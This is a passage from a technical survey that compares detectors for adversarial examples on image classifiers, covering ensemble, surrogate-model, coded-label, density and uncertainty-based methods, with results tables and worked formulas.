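|---|---|---|
| Input and second layer | 0.77 | 95.9% |
| Input and first layer | 0.73 | 89.2% |
| Input only | 0.65 | 77.5% |
| First and second layers | 0.25 | 0.3% |
| Second layer only | 0.22 | 0.3% |
| First layer only | 0.19 | 0.2% |

Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the gradients of the two variants. An attack moves the image along the gradient of the variant it targets. To first order, a step of length $s$ in that direction changes the score of the other variant, whose gradient is $g_2$, by $s\,\|g_2\|\cos\theta$, which is zero if the gradients are perpendicular.

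Similarity and success have a correlation of 0.997 here, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the six variants form two clusters, with and without the input autoencoder. A more direct test used 16 pairs of networks, half trained to have parallel gradients and half perpendicular. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs.

More recently, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models* (Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) compared deep networks with simpler models trained to copy their predictions. For one MNIST network, the simpler model, a nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels, repeated the network's wrong label on at most 3.3% of the successful adversarial examples from each type of attack. On CIFAR-10, simple models did badly on raw pixels, so they were given the network's activations as input instead. Two such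 models both repeated the wrong label on 80% of the images from one PGD attack.

The datasets differ, but shared features are probably the main reason for the gap. An attack that distorts the activations affects every model that depends on them.

### Five networks trained to disagree on noise

A defender can try to train the classifiers apart. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five networks together to label clean images correctly and to disagree on images with random noise. The training uses no attacked images. If $\sigma_n(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from network $n$, $y$ is the true label and $\tilde x$ is the noisy image, the networks minimise

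$$-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{n} \log \sigma_n^{y}(x) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{10}\sum_{n<m} \sigma_n(\tilde x)\cdot\sigma_m(\tilde x).$$

The dot product is near 1 if two networks are confident in the same label and near 0 if they are confident in different ones. It is lower when the networks agree on a noisy image, even if both are right.

At test time, each of the five networks ranks the labels, starting from 0 for the most likely. The detector adds up each label's ranks and uses the lowest total as its measure of disagreement. If three networks put "dog" first and two put it third, its total is 4. The CIFAR-10 detector flags totals above 5, so it would accept this image.

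These are the CIFAR-10 results. The last column is the share of images that the detector didn't flag and the ensemble misclassified, calculated by multiplying the share of unflagged images by the ensemble's error rate on them.

| Change to the image | Flagged | Mislabelled and unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 15% |
| Random noise | 39.2% | 10% |
| FGSM | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| CW, full access to the ensemble | 68.1% | 30% |
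| DeepFool | 42.6% | 35% |
| CW, oblivious attacker | 6.4% | 47% |
| BIM | 48.8% | 50% |
| BIM, also seeking agreement | 27.1% | 49% |

In the last row, the attacker tried to make the networks misclassify the images and agree with each other. Detection fell by almost half, but the ensemble also classified more of the images correctly, so about as many as before were both misclassified and undetected.

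The oblivious CW attack casts more doubt on the underlying idea. The attacker knew nothing of the ensemble, yet more of the images got through than when CW targeted the ensemble directly, and with smaller changes (an average L2 distance of 1.3 instead of 2.3). Training on random noise may be poor preparation for attacks. As the noise calculations of Huang and colleagues showed, very little of a random perturbation points towards a decision boundary, whereas an attack points almost straight at one. Networks can therefore learn to disagree in thousands of harmless directions and still share the few that an attack uses.

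The ensemble also raises many false alarms on noisy images. The noise changed no pixel value by more than 0.02, and the ensemble still labelled 76.9% of the noisy images correctly, but it flagged 39.2% of them.

### Two different architectures

Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues, in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, use two separately trained networks with different architectures so that the networks make different mistakes. They argue that dropout versions of one network, which Feinman and colleagues compare, share too much structure and so react similarly to an attack. On CIFAR-10, the two networks are VGG16 and ResNet50, with test accuracies of 92.5% and 92.0%. A support vector machine receives the ten class probabilities from each network and learns which combinations indicate an attack.

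For each attack method, Monteiro and colleagues used 10,000 images and altered about half of them. They picked one of the two networks at random as the target and increased the change until that network made a mistake. The detection rates on CIFAR-10 were 93% for FGSM, 94% for BIM and 91% for DeepFool, for which Bagnall and colleagues report 42.6%. Detectors usually stayed above 90% accuracy on gradient attacks they had not trained on. Those trained only on blurred or noisy images generalised less well.

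False alarms are more frequent than in Bagnall's ensemble. With half the images attacked, the published accuracies and detection rates imply a false positive rate between about 7% and 11%. The rate could well be higher in use, because the clean images came from both networks' training set, and the networks have probably learned to agree on those images. On new images, each network errs about 8% of the time, and their labels differ whenever only one errs.

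It is also unclear how much of the detection comes from disagreement between the networks. An attack that stops at the first mistake leaves the targeted network almost tied between two labels, and a detector could detect that without a second network. No attack in the experiments was designed to fool both networks at once, although that is the obvious way to attack this design.

### Simple models as a check on a deep network

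A second deep network is expensive, and Feldsar and colleagues replace it with surrogate models: decision trees, nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, logistic regression and support vector machines. Each learns to predict the deep network's labels. They expected these models to be less accurate but to react differently to small perturbations, and they tried three rules for raising an alarm:

- The prediction rule flags an input if the surrogate and the network give different labels.
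- The distance rule adds up the absolute differences between their class probabilities and flags the input if the total, which ranges from 0 to 2, is too large.
- The confidence rule flags the input if the surrogate's highest class probability is too low, whichever label it belongs to.

Suppose the network gives "dog" 0.95 and "cat" 0.05, while a surrogate gives them 0.55 and 0.45. Both predict "dog", so the prediction rule accepts the image. The distance between their outputs is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the surrogate's confidence is 0.55. For logistic regression on CIFAR-10, Feldsar and colleagues set the distance threshold at 0.39 and the confidence threshold at 0.75, so the other two rules would both flag the image.

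Similarly, the surrogates usually gave the PGD images the same wrong label as the network, but apparently with much less confidence. The table shows detection rates on CIFAR-10, with the L-infinity budget in brackets where the attack has one. The last column shows the rates for the prediction and confidence rules combined.

| Attack | Prediction rule | Distance rule | Confidence rule | Combination |
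|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 83.6% | 68.5% | 53.5% | 84.7% |
| DeepFool | 83.0% | 68.4% | 57.3% | 83.3% |
| BIM (0.1) | 85.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD (0.2) | 19.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positives | 4.1% | 5.9% | 7.3% | 4.7% |

Combining the rules helps because they fail on different attacks. However, the perfect scores come from large changes to the input, since even a budget of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255.

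Feldsar and colleagues also chose each group of surrogates from 31 combinations by testing the combinations on examples of the same attacks. When they used no attacked images and always used a single support vector machine, the confidence rule's score on CIFAR-10, which combines detection with false alarms, fell from 89.2 to 83.7. The change made little difference on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

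### Labels written in a random code

An ordinary classifier has to pick one of its classes even for an image that resembles none of them. *Toward Universal Detection of Adversarial Examples via Pseudorandom Classifiers* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the classifier many more possible outputs than classes. For ten classes, each label becomes a random string of five bits, two of which are 1. Each bit indicates whether the image belongs to a random group of four classes. Exactly ten of the 32 possible strings have two 1s, so the other 22 belong to no class, and the detector flags them.

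If "cat" is 11000 and "dog" is 01100, turning a cat into a dog requires switching off the first bit and switching on the third. An attack that changes only one of these bits produces a string with one or three 1s, which is always invalid. The method is also partly an uncertainty-based detector, because the classifier must give a confident output for every bit: any value between 0.1 and 0.9 counts as neither 0 nor 1.

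Training requires no attacked images. To test the codes alone, Zhu and colleagues gave classifiers images with random noise added, within the usual perturbation limits. A classifier with an eleventh class for invalid images, trained on images of random pixels, flagged none of the noisy images. Classifiers with coded labels flagged a large share of those they would otherwise have mislabelled.

The full detector uses several classifiers, each with its own random code. In one test, the attacker built adversarial examples on ordinary networks trained on the same data, and three coded classifiers checked them. On CIFAR-10, 2.1% of the PGD images went undetected, compared with 9.4% for Feature Squeezing and 0.3% and 2.4% for the two versions of the class-by-class detectors from Yin and colleagues. On four other datasets, none went undetected.

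Unfamiliar labels explain part of that success. When the attacker's networks used the same label codes as the defender's, the share of adversarial examples that got through on a traffic-sign dataset rose from zero to about 2%.

### When classifiers make the same mistakes

Zhu and colleagues justify using several classifiers with a formula. If classifier $i$ flags an adversarial example with probability $p_i$, then at least one of $K$ classifiers flags it with probability

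$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{K} (1 - p_i).$$

This holds only if the classifiers fail independently. Random codes and separate training make their failures less alike, but the classifiers still learn from the same images.

Suppose an attack fools the protected classifier and also leads each of four further classifiers to the same wrong label with probability 0.6. If these events are independent, the attack fools all four with probability $0.6^4$, or about 13%. If they are fully dependent, so that an image fooling one always fools the rest, the probability is 60%. The transfer rate to each classifier is the same in both cases, so measuring the classifiers one at a time doesn't show whether the events are dependent.

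Real classifiers probably fall in between. If 20% of attacked images fool every classifier, and the rest fool each one independently half the time, each classifier is again fooled with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, but all four are fooled 25% of the time. Twenty classifiers would all be fooled about 20% of the time, compared with about 4 times in 100,000 if their mistakes were independent. More classifiers help only with images on which their mistakes differ, and an attacker who knows the detector will look for images that fool them all.

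### Putting the scores on one scale

The four designs compare only the classifiers' outputs. A defender could also compute a likelihood and a boundary distance for each classifier. For classifier $m$, with features $\phi_m$ and predicted label $y_m$, a Gaussian fitted to clean examples gives a log density $\log p_m(\phi_m(x) \mid y_m)$. The boundary distance is roughly

$$d_m(x) \approx \min_{c \neq y_m} \frac{L^{(m)}_{c}(x)}{\big\|\nabla L^{(m)}_{c}(x)\big\|},$$

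where $L^{(m)}_c$ is the lead of the predicted class over class $c$. An altered cat might then be an improbable dog just past the boundary for the targeted network, but an ordinary cat at an ordinary distance for the other one.

Raw distances and log densities are not comparable across classifiers. If the features are Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance of clean inputs averages $q$, the number of features, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2q}$. A value of 300 is almost 11 standard deviations above average for a network with 128 features, but 6.6 below average for one with 512. Log densities also depend on the scale of the features. Doubling all 512 features and halving the weights that follow leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the log density by 355.

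Boundary distances at least share a unit, since they all measure changes to the pixels, but the normal range still depends on the network. A distance of 0.3 was ordinary for clean images in Roth and colleagues' network, but it would look suspicious in a network whose clean images averaged 1.

Ranking each score among the same classifier's scores on held-out clean images, as Song and colleagues did with densities, gives a p-value that has the same meaning for every classifier. This matters even for scores based on class probabilities, which always run from 0 to 1. Feldsar and colleagues' distance rule needed thresholds of 1.94 for a decision tree, 0.77 for nearest neighbours and 0.93 for a support vector machine to give each surrogate a false positive rate of 5% on clean MNIST images.

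The combined rule also needs calibrating. If five classifiers each raise false alarms on 5% of clean images and one alarm is enough to flag an image, the overall false alarm rate is 23% if the alarms are independent and 5% if they always coincide. Feldsar and colleagues deal with this by choosing how many surrogates must raise an alarm before the detector flags an input. Clean data can show how often false alarms coincide, but not how often the classifiers will miss the same attack.

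### Moving a detector to a new network

If each network needs its own calibration, it might also need its own detector. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) asked how much of a detector still works when the defender replaces the network it protects. Their detector takes activations from four depths of the network, compresses each set into a list of 128 numbers, and computes how similar the four lists are. A small neural network turns the lists and their similarities into a suspicion score.

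To move the detector to a new network, they keep this scoring part fixed and train new layers to compress that network's activations. They also run the old network on the same input. A correction step compares the two networks' lists and may shift each number in the new network's list by at most 0.1. They tested moves between two sizes of ResNet and from ResNet to MobileNetV2, a different type of network, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and another set of photographs. All the final attacks targeted the classifier and the detector together.

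Overall, the adapted detector had a higher AUROC than both a detector trained from scratch on the new network and the old detector without adaptation. The gains were largest when the two networks were of different types. This suggests that the relations between layers under attack are partly the same across networks, even though the activations differ.

The comparison favours reuse on CIFAR-10 because the detector trained from scratch had at most 100 training steps. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the earlier training of the reused part. For MobileNetV2, the poor result without adaptation is also hard to interpret, because the old compression layers did not fit and were replaced with random ones, whose output would be difficult for any detector to use.

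The moved detector also depends on the old network, which has to keep running. Replacing the old network's activations with zeros lowered the overall AUROC, so they still contribute to detection. Reuse helped least when there was very little data from the new network, which is when a defender would most want it. Training from scratch was competitive in that case.

### What a secret adds

Randomness can keep the attacker from knowing which classifiers will check an input. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* proposes switching autoencoders on and off at random for each image. Three places for autoencoders give eight variants, so an attack on one variant would succeed one time in eight if attacks didn't transfer. But in the paper's experiment, the CW images also fooled most of the variants that clean the input, and they would succeed at least 45% of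 the time against a randomly chosen variant. The protection depends on how many variants fail differently, so choosing at random among similar variants adds little.

Feldsar and colleagues instead keep the surrogates' fitted parameters secret. Their adaptive attacker knows the detection rule and the types of surrogate, has full access to the deep network, and trains substitute surrogates on a similar dataset. On 100 images per dataset, the real surrogates then detected:

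| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 74.3% | 69.3% |
| Distance | 16.8% | 51.5% |
| Confidence | 89.1% | 72.3% |

The distance rule did badly on MNIST even though its parameters were secret. Its thresholds there are so loose that two models can give different labels and still count as close. When Feldsar and colleagues applied the prediction rule to the same images, detection rose from 16.8% to 80.2%.

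Secrecy may not explain the better results for the confidence rule either. On the MNIST attack images, the least confident surrogate had an average confidence of 41%, far below the average threshold of 99.97%. The search had probably failed against the attacker's own surrogates, and a better search might succeed.

Zhu and colleagues use a hash function with a secret key, a tool from cryptography, to replace every pixel value with a code of 32 scrambled numbers before an image reaches a classifier. Equal values always get the same code, but neighbouring values such as 100 and 101 get unrelated ones. An attacker without the key can't compute the codes. Even an attacker with the key gains little from gradients, because they lead to codes that match no pixel value.

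The experiments partly separate the effect of secret keys from that of useless gradients. On CIFAR-100, CW images got past the detector 1.91% of the time when the attacker guessed the keys and 1.95% when the attacker had the real ones. Keeping the keys secret therefore made almost no difference against CW, although it did make PGD less successful on the same dataset. Most of the protection against CW must have come from useless gradients, as it did at first for PixelDefend.

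Zhu and colleagues discuss that precedent. They tried to replace the scrambling with a smooth approximation, but its gradients ranged from $10^{-200}$ to $10^{200}$. Their theorem shows that a point found among the scrambled codes almost never corresponds to a real image, but it doesn't cover an attacker who searches among real images. An attack that only submits images and observes the labels needs neither gradients nor keys. In their tests, such an attack got past the classifiers, though on most datasets it had to change the images more than it did for the other detectors.

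*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts secrets that a defender can easily replace, and these keys only partly meet that standard. Generating a new key takes no time, but each classifier was trained on images scrambled with its old key. After a leak, the defender would have to retrain every classifier, which took 400 passes through the training data for CIFAR-10.

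## Density detectors and uncertainty detectors compared

Training several classifiers takes a lot of computation, and they may still make the same mistakes. Dropout, which switches off random hidden units, gives a defender many versions of one network without extra training, and an uncertainty-based detector can measure how much these versions disagree. A density detector needs only one network, but it must store a record of the clean data. Feinman and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on the same networks and attacks, so their results can be compared directly.

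### Two scores on the same attacks

Their density score is the kernel density estimate given earlier, which is low when the input's features lie far from all the training examples with the predicted label. If its width $\sigma$ is too small, the estimate drops to almost nothing between neighbouring training examples, and if $\sigma$ is too large, the estimate blurs the shape of the class.

For the uncertainty score, they run the input through $T = 50$ random versions of the network. If $\hat y_t$ is the list of class probabilities from version $t$, the score is

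$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\hat y_t\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat y_t\right\|^2.$$

The score is the variance of each class's probability across the versions, added up over the classes. Suppose half of the versions give (0.9, 0.1) and half give (0.1, 0.9). The predictions have an average squared length of 0.82, and the average prediction of (0.5, 0.5) has a squared length of 0.5, so the score is 0.82 - 0.5 = 0.32. If all versions agree, the score is 0.

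Using both density and uncertainty detectors helps because an attacked cat image labelled "dog" can end up in different places. If it lies far from the clean dog images, its density is low. If it lies close to them but also close to the decision boundary, its density looks normal, but versions of the classifier disagree on its label because the boundary shifts slightly from one version to the next.

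The table shows how often each attack made a score more suspicious than the clean original's, and the AUROC of a logistic regression that uses both scores. JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels, and the CW variant used here also changes only a few pixels. One version of BIM stops as soon as the label changes, while the other continues well past that point.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: uncertainty rose | CIFAR-10: density fell | CIFAR-10: AUROC of both | MNIST: uncertainty rose | MNIST: density fell | MNIST: AUROC of both |
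|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.722 | 92.2% | 95.6% | 0.906 |
| BIM, stopping early | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.811 | 99.2% | 98.0% | 0.972 |
| BIM, continuing | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.954 | 60.7% | 90.5% | 0.821 |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.915 | 98.7% | 98.5% | 0.981 |
| CW | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.922 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 0.979 |

The longer version of BIM is the clearest case where density detects an attack that uncertainty misses. On CIFAR-10 it made the sampled networks agree more closely on the wrong label than they had on the right one, but it almost always lowered the density. No attack in the table evades density but not uncertainty. The largest advantage for uncertainty is 7 points, for BIM stopped at the boundary on CIFAR-10. In the detection curves Feinman and colleagues plotted, combining the two scores worked better than using either alone.

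The percentages overstate how well a detector performs, because they compare each attacked image with its original, which a detector doesn't have. FGSM raised the uncertainty of three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images, but the combined detector's AUROC was only 0.72. Its logistic regression had also trained on images from the same attack methods, although Feinman and colleagues describe their detector as oblivious to the attack.

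The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the uncertainty score requires a network with dropout, which many designers were then replacing with batch normalisation. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) nevertheless describes the same score for brain recordings rather than photographs, again with uncertainty for inputs near the clean data and distance for confident mistakes far from it.

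### Entropy and mutual information

Variance is only one way to score disagreement. Let $p_t$ be the class probabilities from sampled network $t$ and $\bar p$ their average. The predictive entropy is

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c,$$

which is 0 for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks:

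$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

If two sampled networks give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the predictive entropy is 0.69. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. If both networks give (0.5, 0.5), the predictive entropy is again 0.69 but the mutual information is 0, because both predictions show the same ambiguity and the networks do not disagree.

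Smith and Gal (2018) argue in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that only disagreement should count as a sign of attack. A scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high entropy even though it is not an attack. Disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, which Smith and Gal expect for images off the data manifold.

They tested this by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives an image like a double exposure, which resembles no real digit. Averaging the compressed codes of an autoencoder gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information peaked for the pixel blends but stayed nearly flat for the autoencoder blends.

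Smith and Gal also explain that variance had worked for earlier researchers because it is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information. *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same approximation. In the example above, the variance is 0.32 and the mutual information 0.37, but the approximation is much worse when the networks agree on the main label. If two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.001 and 0.019 and give "dog" the rest, the mutual information is 0.005 but the variance is only 0.00016. Variance therefore gives much less weight to disagreement about an unlikely class than mutual information does.

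The main test used a ResNet that classifies images as cats or dogs, with dropout only in the retrained final layers and 20 random passes per image. Clean images and images with Gaussian noise both counted as non-adversarial. The AUROCs are for an L-infinity budget of 5, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 scale. MIM is a version of BIM that carries over part of each step into the next.

| Attack | Entropy, ordinary network | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout |
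|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| FGSM | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| MIM | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |

Mutual information was the only useful score, and only for the iterated attacks. When Smith and Gal kept only the FGSM images that had changed the label, its AUROC fell to 0.497, no better than guessing.

Attacked images usually had lower entropy than clean ones, the reverse of what an uncertainty detector assumes. A rule that flagged the most confident predictions would therefore have easily beaten mutual information. That rule is unsuitable for deployment because it would reject the clearest photographs of cats and dogs, and it would fail against attacks that stop at a near tie between two labels. Ma and colleagues found the same reversal with dropout variance.

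Mutual information has a related weakness. It can never exceed the predictive entropy, so an attack that makes the average prediction confident enough also forces the mutual information down. Smith and Gal found that this can happen without an attack. When they mapped the uncertainty of an MNIST network over an autoencoder's latent space, they found regions where the decoded images were nonsense but the network classified them confidently, one of them as a 2. Dropout samples only networks close to a single trained solution, so they can all make the same unfounded extrapolation. Combining several separately trained dropout networks raised the uncertainty in some of these regions.

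Their conclusion that dropout networks are harder to attack does not fit their cats-and-dogs results. With the budget of 5, BIM changed the label of 90.0% of images with dropout on and 75.7% with it off. Dropout also lowered this network's accuracy on clean images, which may partly explain the higher rate.

### Measuring disagreement between features

The two-Gaussian example shows how classifiers can disagree in their log-odds but give almost the same probabilities. Suppose two sampled classifiers have slightly tilted boundaries, with log-odds for class B of $4x_1 - 8 + x_2$ and $4x_1 - 8 - x_2$. At (6, 5), far from all the data, their log-odds are 21 and 11. Despite this large difference, softmax turns both into probabilities above 0.9999, so the mutual information is almost 0. At (2.2, 0), both classifiers give log-odds of 0.8, so the entropy is 0.62 and the mutual information is exactly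 0.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *LiBRe*, avoid the softmax by measuring disagreement between features. They start with a trained network, replace its last block of layers with 20 copies, and fine-tune them. Each training image goes to one randomly chosen copy, which helps the copies to develop differently. The earlier layers remain shared. If copy $t$ gives the input features $z_t$, the score is

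$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|z_t\|^2 - T\left\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t\right\|^2\right].$$

Apart from a factor of $T/(T-1)$, this is Feinman and colleagues' variance formula with features in place of probabilities. On ImageNet, the feature variance had an AUROC of 0.985 for CW and 0.994 for PGD, while the variance of the same network's softmax outputs had 0.107 and 0.361.

LiBRe trains on images with random noise added, but not on attacked images. For each noisy image, training pushes the features from two copies of the network apart until they differ by a set amount. Bagnall and colleagues applied a similar idea to labels, and their ensemble raised many false alarms on harmless noise. LiBRe probably has the same problem, since it is trained to give high uncertainty on noisy images. The detection tests compared attacked images with normal ones, so they do not measure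 false alarms on noise.

In an ablation, Deng and colleagues tried a simpler Bayesian network, in which the weights of the last layers are Gaussian, with and without the noise training. Its AUROC for FGSM was 0.990 with the training and 0.029 without it. Most of the detector's success against FGSM therefore came from learning to react to small random changes, and sampling networks from an approximate Bayesian distribution was not enough on its own.

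### Comparing distributions of hidden outputs

BATer, a detector by Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, combines random networks with a distance to clean data. Every weight in its network is Gaussian, with a learned mean and standard deviation, so each pass draws new weights. The detector works in four steps:

1. It runs the input through the network several times and collects the outputs of selected hidden layers.
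2. It collects the outputs of the same layers for clean training images of the predicted class.
3. For each layer, it computes the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two collections.
4. A logistic regression turns the distances into a decision.

The 1-Wasserstein distance between two equally long lists of numbers is the average gap between matching entries after sorting both lists. For (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 6), the gaps are 1, 1 and 4, so the distance is 2. BATer belongs partly to both families because it generates outputs with random weights but scores them by their distance from clean data. A purely uncertainty-based detector would not need the clean outputs at test time.

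The method pools the outputs of all the neurons in a layer into one list. The distance then takes little compute, but the list doesn't record which neuron produced which value. If an attack swapped the outputs of two neurons, the distance would stay the same even though the next layer might respond very differently.

Li and colleagues compared the Bayesian network with an ordinary one of the same architecture. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for the ten classes ranged from 0.915 to 0.995 with the Bayesian network and from 0.410 to 0.729 with the ordinary one. They attribute the gain to randomness and prove that, to a first-order approximation, random weights can only increase the distance between the outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy. But the detector compares the input with other images of its predicted class, which the proof does not cover. The experiment also changed both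 the trained network and the number of passes, so it can't separate the effect of drawing random weights at test time from the effect of training with them.

Unlike LiBRe, BATer needs attacked images to fit its logistic regression and choose its layers. PGD images stood out most in the deeper layers of the CIFAR-10 network, while CW images did so in some of the early ones, so layers chosen for one attack may work poorly for the other.

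### Direct comparisons between the families

Deng and colleagues tested density and uncertainty detectors on the same ImageNet classifier architecture, a ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They trained separate kernel density and intrinsic dimensionality detectors for each attack, but did not train the dropout detector or LiBRe on any attack. DIM is an iterative attack that randomly transforms the image as it runs so that the resulting adversarial example transfers better to other networks.

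| Attack | Kernel density | Intrinsic dimensionality | Dropout, feature variance | LiBRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.639 | 0.846 | 0.607 | 1.000 |
| BIM | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| CW | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| PGD | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DIM | 0.624 | 0.762 | 0.628 | 1.000 |

The columns for kernel density and dropout are almost the same, with nearly perfect scores for BIM, CW and PGD and poor scores for FGSM and DIM, so the two methods hardly complement each other on this network. LiBRe is slightly worse on the first three attacks and much better on FGSM and DIM. When the attacker built the images on a different network, a ResNet-152, LiBRe had AUROCs of at least 0.982, compared with 0.605 to 0.723 for dropout.

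The attacks accounted for the randomness by targeting the average prediction of the 20 copies, but they were not designed to reduce the feature variance. These numbers therefore apply to an attacker who knows the classifier and ignores the detector.

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison and also measured the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. Each cell below gives the AUROC followed by that detection rate. The ImageNet subset has 143 classes of 64 by 64 pixel images.

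| Data and attack | Kernel density | Intrinsic dimensionality | Log-odds test | BATer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0.945, 6.8% | 0.947, 22.0% | 0.955, 59.1% | 0.980, 60.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.873, 13.6% | 0.957, 38.5% | 0.968, 22.4% | 0.995, 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.791, 1.8% | 0.777, 9.3% | 0.963, 5.9% | 0.971, 81.3% |
| ImageNet subset, CW | 0.811, 19.3% | 0.905, 40.1% | 0.886, 18.5% | 0.941, 14.6% |
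| ImageNet subset, FGSM | 0.914, 46.0% | 0.983, 77.2% | 0.844, 4.2% | 0.989, 56.9% |
| ImageNet subset, PGD | 0.989, 93.0% | 0.991, 82.9% | 0.777, 1.0% | 0.976, 72.9% |

BATer has the highest AUROC of these four detectors in every row except the last. At a false positive rate of 1%, it still detects the most adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, but it does so in no row on the ImageNet subset. Intrinsic dimensionality detects 40.1% of the CW images in that subset and BATer only 14.6%, although BATer has the higher AUROC.

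The log-odds test also does far worse here than in Roth and colleagues' experiments.

To deal with this problem, Aldahdooh and colleagues designed a benchmark that runs the same tests on eight detectors, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The attacks include some that use the classifier's gradients and others that only query its outputs or rely on transfer from a substitute model. The team also released the code and a website where other researchers can add detectors. The shared attacks make detectors comparable, but an adaptive attack has to be designed for each detector separately, so a ranking on the shared set doesn't show how well the detectors would withstand adaptive attacks.

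Newer work tends to combine several kinds of evidence. Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, use a network that recognises types of attack, and then measure how much a classifier's labels, features and confidence change when they flip, blur or otherwise alter the image. An evidential classifier makes the final decision. Such a classifier outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ categories, and in the usual formulation its uncertainty is

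$$u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e_k}.$$

With six categories, the uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the total evidence is 54. Computing it takes one pass, while dropout needs many. The six categories are clean images and five types of attack, so this uncertainty is about what kind of input the detector has received, whereas dropout uncertainty is about what the picture shows.

AEGIS had an AUROC of 0.921 on Tiny ImageNet and beat detectors based on ordinary softmax scores. It was trained on the same five types of attack used to test it. Boughdiri and colleagues acknowledge that new types of adaptive attack remain a risk, and note that Mahalanobis and intrinsic dimensionality detectors often perform worse on deeper networks and more complex data.

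### Confident mistakes in Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that places a probability distribution over functions and updates it to fit the training data. Its variance is a measure of uncertainty, but it is also close to a density. In ordinary Gaussian process regression without noise, the variance at $x$ is

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top K^{-1} k_x,$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two inputs, $k_x$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the training examples, and $K$ holds the similarities among the training examples. With a single training example at distance $d$ and the kernel $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$, the variance is $1 - \exp(-2d^2/\sigma^2)$. It rises with distance exactly where a kernel density falls. The labels do not appear in the formula, so it can't detect that an ordinary-looking cat has the label "dog".

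The two scores differ when the training set contains many similar examples. The kernel density depends on how many there are, while the variance depends mostly on whether there are any. A hundred nearly identical photographs raise the density a hundred times as much as one does, but they lower the variance hardly more than one does.

Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, prefer Gaussian process variance to dropout partly because of this link to the density of the data, which dropout may not track. Their classifier separates photographs from AI-generated images. When they attacked it with FGSM and PGD, Gaussian process variance alone rejected up to 80% of successful attacks. A combination of that variance, dropout entropy and several measures of the network's sensitivity rejected about 61%, but it rarely rejected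 correct predictions. It is hard to say how much of this gap would remain at equal false positive rates.

Early tests of Gaussian processes were also encouraging. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) found that even simple, untuned thresholds on the uncertainty rejected adversarial examples in many settings. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) tested whether an attacker could avoid this rejection. They looked for small changes to an input that made a Gaussian process classifier misclassify it with at least 95% confidence and no more uncertainty than it had about the original.

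They found such changes for every input they tried, although the confidence often ended up just short of the target, at about 94.8%. Also requiring low uncertainty barely increased the size of the changes. On MNIST threes and eights, the average size was 0.029 with the confidence requirement alone and 0.030 with both requirements. On ones and nines, it was 0.053 either way.

The examples also misled Bayesian neural networks that were not used to make them. When Grosse and colleagues built CW images on an ordinary network, the Bayesian network was generally less confident and more uncertain about the ones it mislabelled, which is the pattern a detector relies on. With the new examples, however, it was often confident and certain when it was wrong, and unsure about some images that it labelled correctly. A detector based on uncertainty would have accepted these mistakes and rejected some correct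 answers.

They conclude that such measures cannot serve as a defence. Their experiments were small, with two classes at a time and Gaussian processes trained on 750 examples, and they report distributions of uncertainty instead of detection rates. But the experiments do show that a wrong answer can come without high uncertainty, even when the attacker has no access to the Bayesian network itself.

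### Carlini and Wagner's test of both families

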